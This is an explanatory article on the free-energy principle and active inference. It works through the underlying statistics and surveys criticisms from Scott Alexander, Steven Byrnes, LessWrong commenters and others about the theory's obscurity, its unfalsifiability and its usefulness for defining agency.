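# Objections to the free-energy principle and active inference from AI alignment and rationalist writers

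## What do the free-energy principle and active inference claim?

The free-energy principle is a proposal in theoretical neuroscience and biology. According to the principle, any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Active inference is the accompanying theory of perception and action. In this theory, an agent acts to make its observations match the ones it prefers, and a probability distribution represents its preferences. Both ideas come from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his many collaborators.

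Friston made his name in brain imaging, where he invented statistical parametric mapping, the standard statistical method for deciding which regions of a brain scan show a real effect. He is among the most cited living scientists. The Academy of Medical Sciences' entry *Professor Karl Friston FRS FMedSci* lists his specialities as theoretical neurobiology, neuroimaging and psychiatry. He first proposed the principle as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and a little later as a unified theory of the brain. Its advocates have since applied it to immunology, cognitive anthropology and artificial intelligence, and some offer it as a theory of consciousness or a mathematical theory of every "thing". Maxwell Ramstead, a researcher who works on the principle, describes this expansion in the abstract of a University of Twente *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), and admits that such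 varied claims are hard to reconcile.

The statistics underneath are standard, and the critics mostly accept them. The dispute starts with what Friston builds on top.

### Surprise and variational free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It combines a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation arrives, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of an observation given a particular hidden state. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, uses vision as an example. The hidden state might be the orientation of a line on an object's surface, and the observation is the firing of cells in the retina. The link between the two is noisy, so several orientations could explain the same firing. The claim is only that the brain computes as if it had such a model, so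 the brain need not contain an explicit one.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(o). It is zero for an observation that the model treats as certain, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, call being out of water a "surprising" state for a fish, they mean that it is improbable under the model that goes with being a fish, whether or not the fish feels startled.

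After an observation, an ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule to move from the prior to the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given that observation. The rule divides by p(o), which is a sum over every possible hidden state. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), a paper on modelling visual decision-making, points out that this sum is generally intractable outside toy problems.

Variational inference gets round the sum by adjusting a guess. One picks a manageable family of distributions, takes a member q from it, and alters q until it lies as close to the posterior as the family allows. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This looks circular, because measuring the distance to the posterior seems to require the posterior. Variational free energy removes the circle.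 Its definition is:

**F = KL(q || posterior) + surprise**

The posterior equals p(o, s) divided by p(o), where s is the hidden state. Substituting this into the formula cancels the p(o) terms, and F becomes the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s). This can be computed because it depends only on the prior, the likelihood and q, which are all known. Surprise does not depend on q, so the q that minimizes F also minimizes the divergence. Since a divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound.

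For example, an agent might hear a rattle at the door, caused by either a visitor or the wind. Its model gives each cause a prior probability of 0.5. A visitor would produce the rattle with probability 0.8, and the wind would produce it with probability 0.2. The overall probability of a rattle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.8 for the visitor and 0.2 for the wind.

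| Belief q (visitor, wind) | KL divergence from posterior | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1, 0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

If the agent ignores the rattle and keeps its belief at 0.5 and 0.5, F is 0.916. If it moves to the posterior, F drops to its minimum of 0.693. If it becomes certain that a visitor has come, F is, with these numbers, also 0.916. The surprise column stays the same throughout because the agent's current beliefs can't change how probable its model made the rattle.

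F can also be split into complexity (how far q has moved from the prior) plus inaccuracy (how badly q accounts for the observation). If q stays at the prior, complexity is 0 and inaccuracy is 0.916; at the posterior, they are 0.193 and 0.500. By this measure, good beliefs gain the most accuracy for the least revision.

Despite its name, the free-energy principle is not a principle of thermodynamics. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, say that variational free energy is a different kind of quantity from the free energy of statistical mechanics. Both formulas contain an entropy, a measure of uncertainty or spread, but in the variational case it is the entropy of a set of beliefs about the outside world, not of the system's own internal states. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) contains the same warning.

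### Changing beliefs and changing the world

Friston matches each of the two terms in the formula for F to something an organism does. Perception shrinks the divergence by changing q, while action can reduce the surprise by changing what the organism observes next. Pezzulo and colleagues say that treating both under one formal rule is one of the key innovations of active inference. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) adds learning, in which the agent changes the parameters of the generative model.

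Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.95 to sensing a normal body temperature and 0.05 to sensing cold. If the animal senses cold, the surprise is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00 nats. However well the animal works out why it is cold, perception can't bring F below that value. But if the animal acts, by moving into the sun and warming up, its next observation has a surprise of only about 0.05 nats, and F can then fall that low.

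In this example the number 0.95 has quietly changed its job. It started as a forecast and ended up working like the setting on a thermostat, because the animal warms itself in order to make the forecast come true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, illustrates the same move with pizza. Someone's internal probabilities favour eating a slice, and the senses report no slice. The person can give up the prediction or go and get the pizza, and either one removes the mismatch. (Schwarz thinks this a hopeless account of why anyone reaches for pizza.)

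Active inference formalizes the double role through prior preferences, a probability distribution over future observations that encodes the agent's goals by giving wanted outcomes a high probability. Gershman states that the utility of an outcome equals the logarithm of its prior probability, so an outcome with probability 0.9 has a utility of −0.11, and one with probability 0.1 has a utility of −2.30. The usual justification is evolutionary. Animals that spent much time in harmful states left fewer descendants, so the survivors inherited the belief that such states are improbable. "Belief", like "surprise", is a technical term here. In a discussion titled *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you*, Roman Leventov, who defends the theory on the forum LessWrong, explains that the word means only a probability distribution.

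An agent that plans ahead doesn't yet have the future observations that the formula for F requires, so it scores each plan by its expected free energy. This score combines how well the plan's likely outcomes fit the agent's prior preferences with how much the agent expects to learn.

### Four ideas that share a vocabulary

The term "free energy" appears in variational Bayes, predictive coding, the free-energy principle and active inference, and both supporters and critics of Friston conflate the four. They are different kinds of thing, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

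**Variational Bayes** is the computing method used in the rattle example. Physicists developed the basic idea and machine-learning researchers adopted it, and it involves no claim about brains. It makes the calculation feasible by restricting q. A common restriction treats the components of the hidden state as independent, so that someone guessing a stranger's height and weight would estimate each separately. This causes systematic errors when the components are related, as they are here, since tall people tend to weigh more.

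The hypothesis that the brain uses this method could be false, since the brain might instead approximate Bayes' rule by random sampling, for instance. Schwarz distinguishes this hypothesis from a much weaker one that people often express in the same words. Any system that gets close to the Bayesian posterior, by whatever means, will have low free energy. So "the brain minimises free energy" can mean that the brain runs a particular algorithm, or only that its perception is roughly Bayesian. Similarly, Gershman finds that if nothing restricts the choice of q, minimising F is exact Bayesian inference, and for an observer who takes no actions the principle predicts nothing that the older "Bayesian brain" hypothesis did not.

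**Predictive coding** is a theory of the cortex in which higher levels send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower levels send back only the errors, the part of the signal that the predictions missed. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of it in 1999. According to *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, their model was mostly heuristic until Friston showed that the quantity it minimised was a variational free energy. Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), sets out the derivation. If q and the generative model are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), F reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by how reliable the signal is, plus terms that depend on the variances. Gradient descent on F then yields the update rules of predictive coding.

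Friston's derivation of predictive coding relies heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Gershman notes that it also requires a hierarchical model, a q that splits into independent parts, a quadratic approximation to F, and a particular downhill method of optimisation. Predictive coding follows from these assumptions together, not from free-energy minimisation in general. Gershman thinks the combination has ample experimental support. But experiments that confirmed predictive coding would confirm only this combination, and a failed prediction could be blamed on any of the assumptions.

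**The free-energy principle** is far more general than either. Many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues start by assuming that a thing exists and ask what it must therefore do. They define a thing by its Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the system's inside and outside statistically independent once the set is known, so that observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which influence the outside. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states would be those of the cell membrane, the active states those of the protein filaments just beneath it that move the cell, and the internal states those of everything further in.

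The next premise is that a lasting thing keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states. Average surprise is the same quantity as entropy (see the glossary in *From Representation to Enactment*, 2025), so a system whose surprise stays low on average stays mostly within a limited set of states. Given a blanket and such a set of states, Friston and his co-authors argue that the inside of the system will look as if it were inferring the state of the outside and acting on the result. They grant that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. To get a theory that experiments could refute, someone has to commit to a specific generative model for a specific creature.

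**Active inference** is the theory of action, with the prior preferences and the scoring of plans described above. It has more than one version. In the one closest to predictive coding, the brain predicts the sensations that a movement would produce, and reflexes move the limb until the prediction holds. The brain sends the muscles no commands. The version for planning works with discrete choices, such as which way to turn in a maze, and compares whole sequences of actions. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* describes active inference as a set of axioms for building models, and says that this flexibility makes it notoriously hard to understand. Friston has also used the name for the free-energy principle itself. A reader's comment under Schwarz's post quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that he and his colleagues now called the principle active inference, a name "slightly less pretentious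 for non-mathematicians".

### The critics and their interest in the theory

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many who work on it belong to, or write for, the rationalist community, a loose network with a long-standing interest in probability and the risks of advanced AI, whose main forum is LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known essayists, brought the free-energy principle to its attention in March 2018 with *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*. Several alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, discussed the essay in the comments on its LessWrong copy.

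Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and works on the safety of future AI that might resemble the brain, wrote the most systematic attack, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He posted it in 2023 and last revised it in June 2026. Byrnes rejects the principle only as a grand theory of the entire brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart rate. He accepts that the cortex has a generative model, that it predicts incoming sensations and learns from its errors, and that it interprets sensations in a roughly Bayesian way. He also doesn't object when a neuroscientist's calculations along these lines include a term for variational free energy.

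Millidge has worked on the theory he criticizes. Besides writing the thesis, he supplied an analogy that Friston and colleagues credit to him in a footnote, and Byrnes thanks him for patiently trying to explain the theory. Leventov defends the theory in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), which goes through Byrnes's objections one at a time and finds none of them both valid and strong. He nevertheless regards active inference as already "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but only in the sense that Newtonian mechanics is, and still expects it to be useful.

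Friston's framework drew so much attention from people worried about AI because it promised a general account of agents, not just a theory of the cortex. Arguments about dangerous AI often refer to what a system wants and believes, but no agreed definition settles whether a given machine wants or believes anything. The framework offers candidate definitions. The Markov blanket marks the agent's boundary, the distribution q represents its beliefs, and prior preferences represent its goals. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), an alignment paper by supporters of the approach, builds on active inference because it covers perception, learning and action with a single function.

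Jeff Beck made the fullest case for this use of the theory in the comments under Byrnes's post. He compared it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a reward signal. He argued that RL takes the boundary of the agent for granted and gives no way to determine whether his brain ends at the base of his skull, at his fingertips or at the objects on his desk. He also argued that RL does not separate beliefs from goals. When a model of someone's behaviour fails, the error may be in the beliefs it assigned or in the reward, and the behaviour alone is not enough to tell which. Beck compared the problem to one in set theory, where mathematicians did not discover that the everyday notion of a set was contradictory until they tried to make it precise. He suggested that the notion of a belief might have the same flaw, and that nobody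 would know without a formal account of how matter comes to have beliefs.

Byrnes was not persuaded. He replied that if he understands the algorithm a robot runs, he can work out what the robot will do, and a rigorous definition of its beliefs would add little. But he said he would be interested in a definition of "agent" that included people and excluded rocks and flames. If someone used the principle to produce one, he would first try to restate it without mentioning the principle.

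## Why did so many careful readers fail to understand Friston?

Alexander's 2018 essay is largely an account of his failure to understand Friston. He found an online community of people who didn't understand Friston either, with a parody Twitter account and jokes about Markov blankets. Some of them knew far more mathematics than he did.

His best example comes from the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*. Fifteen brain-imaging researchers in Columbia University's psychiatry department, who together held well over $10 million in US government grants, spent an hour and a half trying to understand an article that Friston had published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2010. The group included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist, but they could not make sense of it. The organiser then asked a physicist at Princeton, a neurophysiologist at Stanford and a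 neurobiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, and got no further. The organiser was almost certainly Peter Freed, because he reviewed that article in the same journal, along with three others that Friston wrote or co-wrote (Freed, 2010). The readers' failure could mean that the article is badly written or that it has little substance.

Alexander would normally have given up at this point. But as a psychiatrist he wanted to understand Friston's explanation of depression, and he could not reconcile Friston's obscure writing with his standing in the field. Friston had also made very large claims, writing that with free energy "nearly every aspect of [brain] anatomy and physiology starts to make sense", and that life arose "inevitably and emergently" from the primordial soup.

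### Alexander's four meanings

Alexander concluded that readers were confused partly because "free energy" had several uses, and he distinguished four. Schwarz had already identified two of them, the claim that the brain runs the variational algorithm and the weaker claim that its perception is roughly Bayesian.

In an interview that Alexander quotes at length, Friston also says that creatures like us act to resolve uncertainty, which is why a person who enters a dark room turns on the light. Alexander found it hard to believe that this explains the desire for money, sex or friendship. He asked a neuroscientist whether he had misread the interview, and the neuroscientist said he had not.

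The last meaning is a formal account of homeostasis, how a body keeps its internal conditions steady. A living human body stays close to 98 degrees Fahrenheit and 70 heartbeats a minute, out of all the possible combinations of temperature and heart rate. On this reading, anything that keeps itself within such a range is doing something like Bayesian inference.

Friston's favourite illustration shows how much these meanings differ. When he was eight, he watched woodlice in a garden and realised that they were not looking for shade. They collected there only because they moved faster in the sun and slower out of it. Friston calls this exactly the principle behind his theory. Alexander could not see what woodlice had to do with the rest of it. They fit the account of homeostasis but not the claim about motivation, because a woodlouse that merely slows down in the shade isn't trying to find anything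 out.

Alexander tentatively described the principle as an attempt to unify perception, thought, homeostasis and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between an organism's models and the world. He followed this summary with "Or something", said he couldn't tell whether the idea was useful, a pleasant way of looking at things or meaningless, and asked his readers for help. He also asked whether the principle, if true, would limit the goals an artificial mind could have.

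### Readers who tried to work it out

The commenter jamii had already tried to get an answer from Friston in person after a guest lecture, then spent several days applying the published papers to a multi-armed bandit. In this standard problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide how often to try each. It was a fair test because the problem is small, its existing solutions are well understood, and active inference is supposed to determine how much an agent should explore.

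In the comments on Alexander's essay, jamii reported that very few of the papers contained concrete examples. Those that did often skipped important steps in the mathematics, and their notation was inconsistent. Friston did not seem to have released the code for his game-playing simulations, and the papers implemented different models. Jamii was leaning towards the view that the theory was empty, because many people claimed to understand it but none had produced an accessible worked example or used it to solve even a trivial problem. A Python notebook that solved a bandit problem would have revived jamii's interest.

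Friston's "Reinforcement learning or active inference" contains the most complete model jamii found, in which a simulated car has to get out of a valley. If the car were only avoiding prediction errors, it should stay at the bottom, but it climbs, and jamii could not see why. Another commenter, Eli Sennesh, explained that Friston first exposes the car to the route he wants it to take, and during this stage the car can only perceive. He then switches off perceptual learning, so the car can no longer revise what it expects and can reduce free energy only by driving the route. Sennesh called this "downright cheating", which is harsh, since a modeller has to put the goal in somewhere. But a reader who missed the switch would credit free-energy minimisation with the destination and the choice to act instead of changing expectations, both of which Friston had supplied by hand.

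A similar exchange took place on Alexander's own blog. A commenter who had spent more than two years working on the theory and building it into robots called it simple and a game changer. They admitted that it took 25 of Friston's papers to get a general idea of one term, "expected precision", and more work to learn how to program it. A biologist then asked for a free-energy model of how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar, one of the simplest behaviours known. The commenter proposed a bacterium that senses when it is full, prefers to rest, and can tell whether there is more sugar ahead.

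The biologist replied that real *E. coli* does none of this. It has no sensor for being full, its flagella never stop, and it cannot detect a difference in concentration without moving. It swims, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again, delaying the next tumble while the sugar is increasing. (Friston's woodlice behave in much the same way.) The biologist could not tell whether the commenter had the facts wrong, the framework could not fit them, or the framework could fit any facts at all. The commenter then offered a different model in the same vocabulary.

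### A language for writing models

Sennesh had an explanation that accounts for both episodes. At the time, Sennesh was a doctoral student in a laboratory allied with Friston's branch of neuroscience and had spent two years, in Sennesh's words, "banging my head" on the free-energy papers. Sennesh had also presented the material the previous March at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, and reported that everyone there was exactly as confused as Alexander. This is one speaker's recollection of one talk, and the talk itself may have caused the confusion.

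Sennesh describes the principle as a "domain-specific language", a notation designed for one kind of task. It is more like "supervised learning", the general practice of training a system on labelled examples, than like a particular trained network. Almost any program that uses variational inference and has variables for action "implements" the principle in some way, which is why jamii found different models in different papers. Sennesh added that these models often make very different predictions about the world, and that Friston "kinda pretends they're all the same" because he optimises them all by the same method.

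Sennesh drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Sennesh argued that Friston's work is mostly about the algorithm and the hardware, but that Friston presents it as an answer about what the brain computes. Elsewhere in the discussion, Sennesh compared studying Friston's work to learning the grammar of the programming language C. This would not teach someone how the video game Half-Life 2 works, but it would teach a great deal to someone who had been staring at the game with no idea that programs existed.

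Sennesh advises readers of a paper on active inference to look for the generative model, then for the method of inference, and above all for which predictions the agent revises and which it fulfils by acting. A reader who makes that last check on the example of the car in the valley quickly finds the trick. The car fulfils all its predictions about the route by acting, because Friston froze them.

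If Sennesh is right, the bacterium episode is also easy to explain. The vocabulary didn't contain the facts about *E. coli*, so the commenter had to supply them. The theory would then be meaningful but offer less than advertised, because a notation can help people state an explanation of the brain's anatomy without providing one.

### Bad writing, double meanings and missing arguments

Not all the complaints in these threads count against the theory. Skipped steps, inconsistent notation and a shortage of examples are faults of writing, which someone else could fix without making the theory any more or less true.

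Terms with double meanings are a more serious problem. One of Alexander's readers noticed that the glossary of the 2010 article that the Columbia group couldn't understand gives "cross entropy" as another name for the KL divergence. Cross-entropy is actually the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution. In the earlier example of the rattle at the door, an agent with exactly the right beliefs has a KL divergence of 0 from the posterior but a cross-entropy of 0.500. Other writers mix the terms too, which is harmless when the first distribution is fixed, because whatever minimises one then minimises the other. But in variational inference the first distribution is q, which changes during the minimisation, so the two quantities can have different minima.

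*Book review* (2026), an assessment of the field's main textbook, also translates "free energy" in several ways: as uncertainty, surprise, prediction error and the discrepancy between model and world. The rattle example shows why these can't all be right. If the agent moves from the correct belief, a 0.8 probability that a visitor has come, to certainty that one has, its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of q, falls from 0.500 to 0. But its free energy rises and its surprise stays the same. A reader who takes free energy to mean uncertainty will therefore wrongly expect free energy to fall in this case.

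Alexander had run into this problem without the numbers. Some of what he read equated minimising surprise with making one's model more accurate, but improving a model's accuracy means going out to explore, whereas avoiding surprise seems to mean staying in a dark room. Replying to a related confusion in the comments, Sennesh wrote that Friston always means surprise under a generative model, and that "the whole thing" falls apart if readers take him to mean how unusual the incoming data are in themselves. Careful definitions clear up such confusion if the argument still works when each word keeps one meaning, but if the argument depends on a word changing its meaning, they reveal that a step is missing.

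Some readers thought the argument was missing a step, which is an objection to the theory. A commenter on Alexander's blog had no trouble understanding a short 2009 paper by Friston, which proposed a definite model of human perception and action that could well be false. The commenter wanted to know why anyone should think it true. The paper cited the 2010 article for details, so the commenter skimmed that article for a derivation or motivation of the equations and found "exactly nothing". In particular, the commenter found no justification for the claim that learning in the brain reduces a KL divergence rather than some other measure of error.

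Sennesh answered this objection by recommending that people read Friston less literally, as someone who offers a set of techniques and shows their worth by applying them. This is sensible advice to a working scientist, but it gives up the specific claim about the brain instead of defending it. The commenter had only skimmed the article, and a justification may exist elsewhere in Friston's work. Still, clearer prose would answer the complaint only if it included the missing argument. Roman Leventov, who defends the theory, similarly complains that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the free-energy principle to active inference.

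### Does obscurity count as evidence?

A reader who can't follow the arguments might still judge the theory by its obscurity. The commenter tailcalled defended doing so in the discussion under Leventov's 2023 reply to Steven Byrnes. Leventov had cited an experiment in which cultured neurons appeared to learn the video game Pong, and suggested that the result was hard to explain without active inference. Tailcalled did not know enough neuroscience to judge this, and relied on the general rule that people who understand something well can usually explain it clearly. Because Byrnes writes clearly and advocates of active inference write a lot that is incomprehensible, tailcalled concluded that Byrnes was more likely to be right.

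Leventov granted that the literature is confusing and partly excused Byrnes's misunderstandings for that reason. But he thought clarity was a poor guide to quality, since Byrnes's post was easy to follow yet, in his view, consisted largely of opinions without arguments. He gave more weight to writing that cites sources and shows knowledge of the relevant philosophy. He regarded the principle as a mathematical tool that needs no evidence of its own and whose value lies in being a general framework. Tailcalled replied that if readers kept arriving at the same low opinion, the people who wrote the literature were to blame.

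Obscure writing is evidence of an empty theory only to the extent that empty theories produce it more often than sound ones do. Technical work baffles outsiders in either case, so the confusion at Columbia and MIRI is weak evidence. The experience of someone who persisted is more informative. After two years, Sennesh could explain in a few paragraphs what the models do and which misreadings to avoid, and jamii found the explanation "much more informative than most of the papers". Sennesh could not have done that if the theory were empty, but the theory Sennesh explained was much more modest than the one Friston had advertised.

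A commenter on Alexander's blog suggested that a junior researcher who wrote like Friston would have been corrected, whereas a famous one can leave readers to work out what he means. If so, Friston's standing explains how papers this hard to understand got published, and it also weakens the usual reason for assuming that a much-cited paper must contain something worthwhile. Suspicion of his work also exists within neuroscience. Gomez-Marin (2022), a neuroscientist who wants more theory in the field, warns in *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer* that metaphors turned into mathematical models can become "mindless metaphysics".

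Tailcalled's rule is most useful for deciding what to read. Leventov eventually admitted that he had only skimmed the Pong paper, and tailcalled objected to having spent effort on a study that its advocate had not checked. The rule stops being useful as a test of truth once somebody states a claim clearly, as Leventov did in the same thread when he explained what active inference means by a goal. Tailcalled then asked why anyone should represent a goal by a probability distribution rather than a utility function, a question about the theory that would remain even if Friston wrote clearly.

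### What the field did about it

Some of the theory's supporters agree with the complaints about presentation. Jeff Beck, who defends the principle as a definition of agency, told Byrnes that presentation was certainly a big problem. He thought the papers should have begun with information theory and left the equations for random motion to a footnote. Instead, they begin with the equations of physics and work towards information, inference and belief.

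The field also lacked agreed terms. ActInfLab (2021), an online group devoted to active inference, held a symposium with Friston 11 years after the publication of the article that the Columbia group had tried to read. One organiser said the lab had perhaps started from the idea that someone should write a textbook, and the first question to Friston was how to determine the theory's core ideas and terms.

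The textbook *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022) came out in March 2022. Friston admits in a note that he "did not write much of this book". It offers two ways into the subject: a "low road" that starts from perception as inference, which is close to the order Beck wanted, and a "high road" that starts from what an organism must do to go on existing. A later chapter gives a recipe for designing models. The preface says the book will avoid both the physics and the philosophy, and describes getting the generative model right for a given creature as "the big challenge". Sennesh had said much the same four years earlier, when he wrote that the notation is the easy part and the scientist still has to write the model.

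Even the textbook contained errors. MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* changes "maximisation of expected free energy" to minimisation in one passage and reverses "from observations to states" in another. Misprints are normal in a first edition, but a beginner who trusted these would have learned two central ideas backwards.

Other introductions take different routes. "The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple", despite its title, still starts from physics and works toward inference. Parr's website has a graphical introduction to the physics, adapted from a series of seminars. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) trace Friston's career through five equations, in roughly the order he came to them.

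Jamii's complaint about code may have been unfair even in 2018, because Friston's group distributes MATLAB routines for active inference inside SPM, its free brain-imaging software. In 2022 a team that included Beren Millidge and Friston released pymdp, a library for building such agents in Python, the language jamii had asked for. Anyone can now run an active inference agent without first decoding the papers. Jamii also asked whether active inference does anything that older methods don't, and a software library doesn't settle that.

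Friston seems never to have answered Alexander's essay in print. The closest he comes is a general remark about how people read him, in *The Physics of 'As If'*. He observes that a careful reader of the founding papers will find many phrases like "as if" and "appears to". With those words, a sentence about what a brain or a cell infers describes how its behaviour looks from outside and makes no claim about what is going on inside it.

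## If the principle cannot be false, what use is it?

Friston does not present the free-energy principle as something an experiment could refute. In Sobrado's interview with him, *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, he calls it a principle in the physicist's sense, not a theory. He sees it as a tool or method like Hamilton's principle of least action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion. Mel Andrews, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, thinks that asking whether the free-energy principle is true is a category mistake, because it is not a claim about how the world is.

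Steven Byrnes accepts that the principle can't be refuted, and for that reason he questions what anyone gains by thinking about it.

### What Byrnes attacks and what he leaves alone

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* opens with ideas about the cortex that Byrnes accepts, such as that it learns from its prediction errors. He notes that researchers far from Friston's circle agree, including the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. He also thinks the cortex's model includes the person's own actions, so someone about to stand up predicts both that the chair will shift and that their muscles will carry out the movement. Byrnes exempts the hypothesis that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference from his criticism because, unlike the principle, it could be false.

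The philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes a similar position in *A preposterous principle?*, as one way to limit Friston's idea. On this view, the brain tests hypotheses for some purposes but also has many other evolved mechanisms. Byrnes roughly agrees. He compares the brain to the body, where the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, and he feels no need for a grand theory covering both. A commenter replied that biology does have such theories, since shoulders and kidneys both consist of cells that build proteins from DNA, and both evolved. But the commenter also thought that real unifications were rare and fake ones common, and that what they had read about free energy looked more like a fake.

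Byrnes learned about the principle mainly from five books, by Andy Clark, Hohwy, Mark Solms, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Anil Seth, plus some papers (including Friston's) and blog posts. He added this list in May 2023, two months after posting. Friston wrote none of the books, so Byrnes may have absorbed a looser version of the principle than its specialists would defend. That matters more for his complaints about how people write than for his main argument, which needs only a point that Friston concedes. Byrnes's later revisions don't change the main argument. In December 2024 he added an objection about wanting and expecting, and in June 2026 he clarified a thought experiment about a lizard and what he means by an explicit prediction.

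### A truth that one can ignore

Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, by which he means that it follows from its premises by logic alone. Every theorem of mathematics is a tautology in this sense. Even Fermat's Last Theorem, he remarks, is arguably a fancy way of writing 0 = 0. He gives the premises of the free-energy principle as something like "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity". If the principle follows from those premises, then so does anything that follows from the principle, and one can go straight from the premises to the conclusion. Byrnes is therefore entitled, as he puts it, never to think about the principle. (He takes for granted that the derivation works, which other critics dispute.)

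Byrnes recognizes that mathematical truths cannot be false either, and that this doesn't make them all useless. He compares two that one could do without. According to Noether's theorem, whenever the laws of physics have a symmetry, there is a corresponding quantity that never changes. For example, the laws are the same in every direction, so an isolated molecule keeps the same angular momentum. A physicist could prove this about the molecule without mentioning Noether, but Byrnes says that if an examiner forbade him to use the theorem, he would end up writing something very like its general proof. People who try to avoid the theorem keep arriving at it anyway. A piece of mathematical trivia, such as the fact that 111 squared is 12,321, is just as certain, but it comes up only if someone mentions it.

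Byrnes classes the free-energy principle as trivia. He has found every concrete claim he has seen so far about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without it. He thinks the idea that the cortex learns from its prediction errors is true and important, but people can understand that idea without the principle, and someone thought of it long before the principle existed.

A commenter who later reviewed the post drew a further consequence from a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

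**P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)**

A reasoner's present confidence in H is thus a weighted average of the confidence they would have after each result. If seeing E would raise that confidence, failing to see E must lower it. No result can lower a reasoner's confidence in a tautology, so no result can raise it either. An experiment that supports a model built with the free-energy principle is therefore not evidence for the principle itself. But a run of successful models that nobody would have built without the principle would be good evidence that it is useful.

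### Bacteria, rocks and learning

The principle applies to bacteria as well as to people. Byrnes wants to know how human curiosity works, and what the neurons running from the retrosplenial cortex to the superior colliculus signal. These questions have no real counterparts in bacteria, so he finds it odd to expect a principle that holds equally for bacteria and people to be a helpful first step. Gomez-Marin similarly quotes the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin: "a theory that can explain everything explains nothing".

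In that form, the argument would also count against the laws of physics, which, as one reader pointed out, apply to both bacteria and brains. Byrnes admitted that his line had been a "cheap shot" and gave a better version, based on how much a principle rules out. Given a starting state, the laws of physics determine what happens next. Another commenter added that physics rules out teleportation and energy from nothing, which is worth knowing about both bacteria and people. But the fact that a creature keeps its internal conditions steady and its body intact rules out very little. Such a creature may turn on the light in a dark room, as Friston says people do to resolve uncertainty, or leave it off.

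Byrnes thinks that writers on free energy often miss this. They state the principle and then claim, as if it followed, that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. That may be true of a particular organism, but it is a hypothesis about that organism. Byrnes suggests checking such claims by imagining the simplest thing that maintains itself and asking whether it must have the property. An organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for machinery that learns about its surroundings, yet the principle would still apply to it. Byrnes says the example is unrealistic, but one possible case is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity. On a more charitable reading, the writers mean only that the principle makes it obvious that learning may help an organism survive, but Byrnes replies that this was already obvious.

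Roman Leventov thinks Byrnes is wrong about this. He argues that the principle implies that even rocks "learn" about their environment, because a rock's temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. One can estimate the air temperature from a rock's temperature, but the claim that an agent learns a model does not follow from the principle if "learning" has the meaning neuroscientists usually give it. The claim follows only if "learning" includes what rocks do, and then it has no bearing on how brains differ from rocks. A writer who proves the claim in this broader sense but lets readers assume the usual one has not discovered anything about brains. Friston's "as if" guards against this misreading, but only in the sentences where it appears.

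### Other principles that apply to everything

Another commenter parodied Byrnes's section headings by rewriting them to be about Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics that describes a system by its positions and momenta. The parody claimed that Hamiltonian mechanics is almost an unfalsifiable tautology, that it is probably a bad starting point for understanding atoms because it applies to stars too, and that it lumps together where a particle is and where it is going, which is very unnatural. Physicists find Hamiltonian mechanics indispensable, so the commenter suspected that Byrnes's argument would count against any abstract view.

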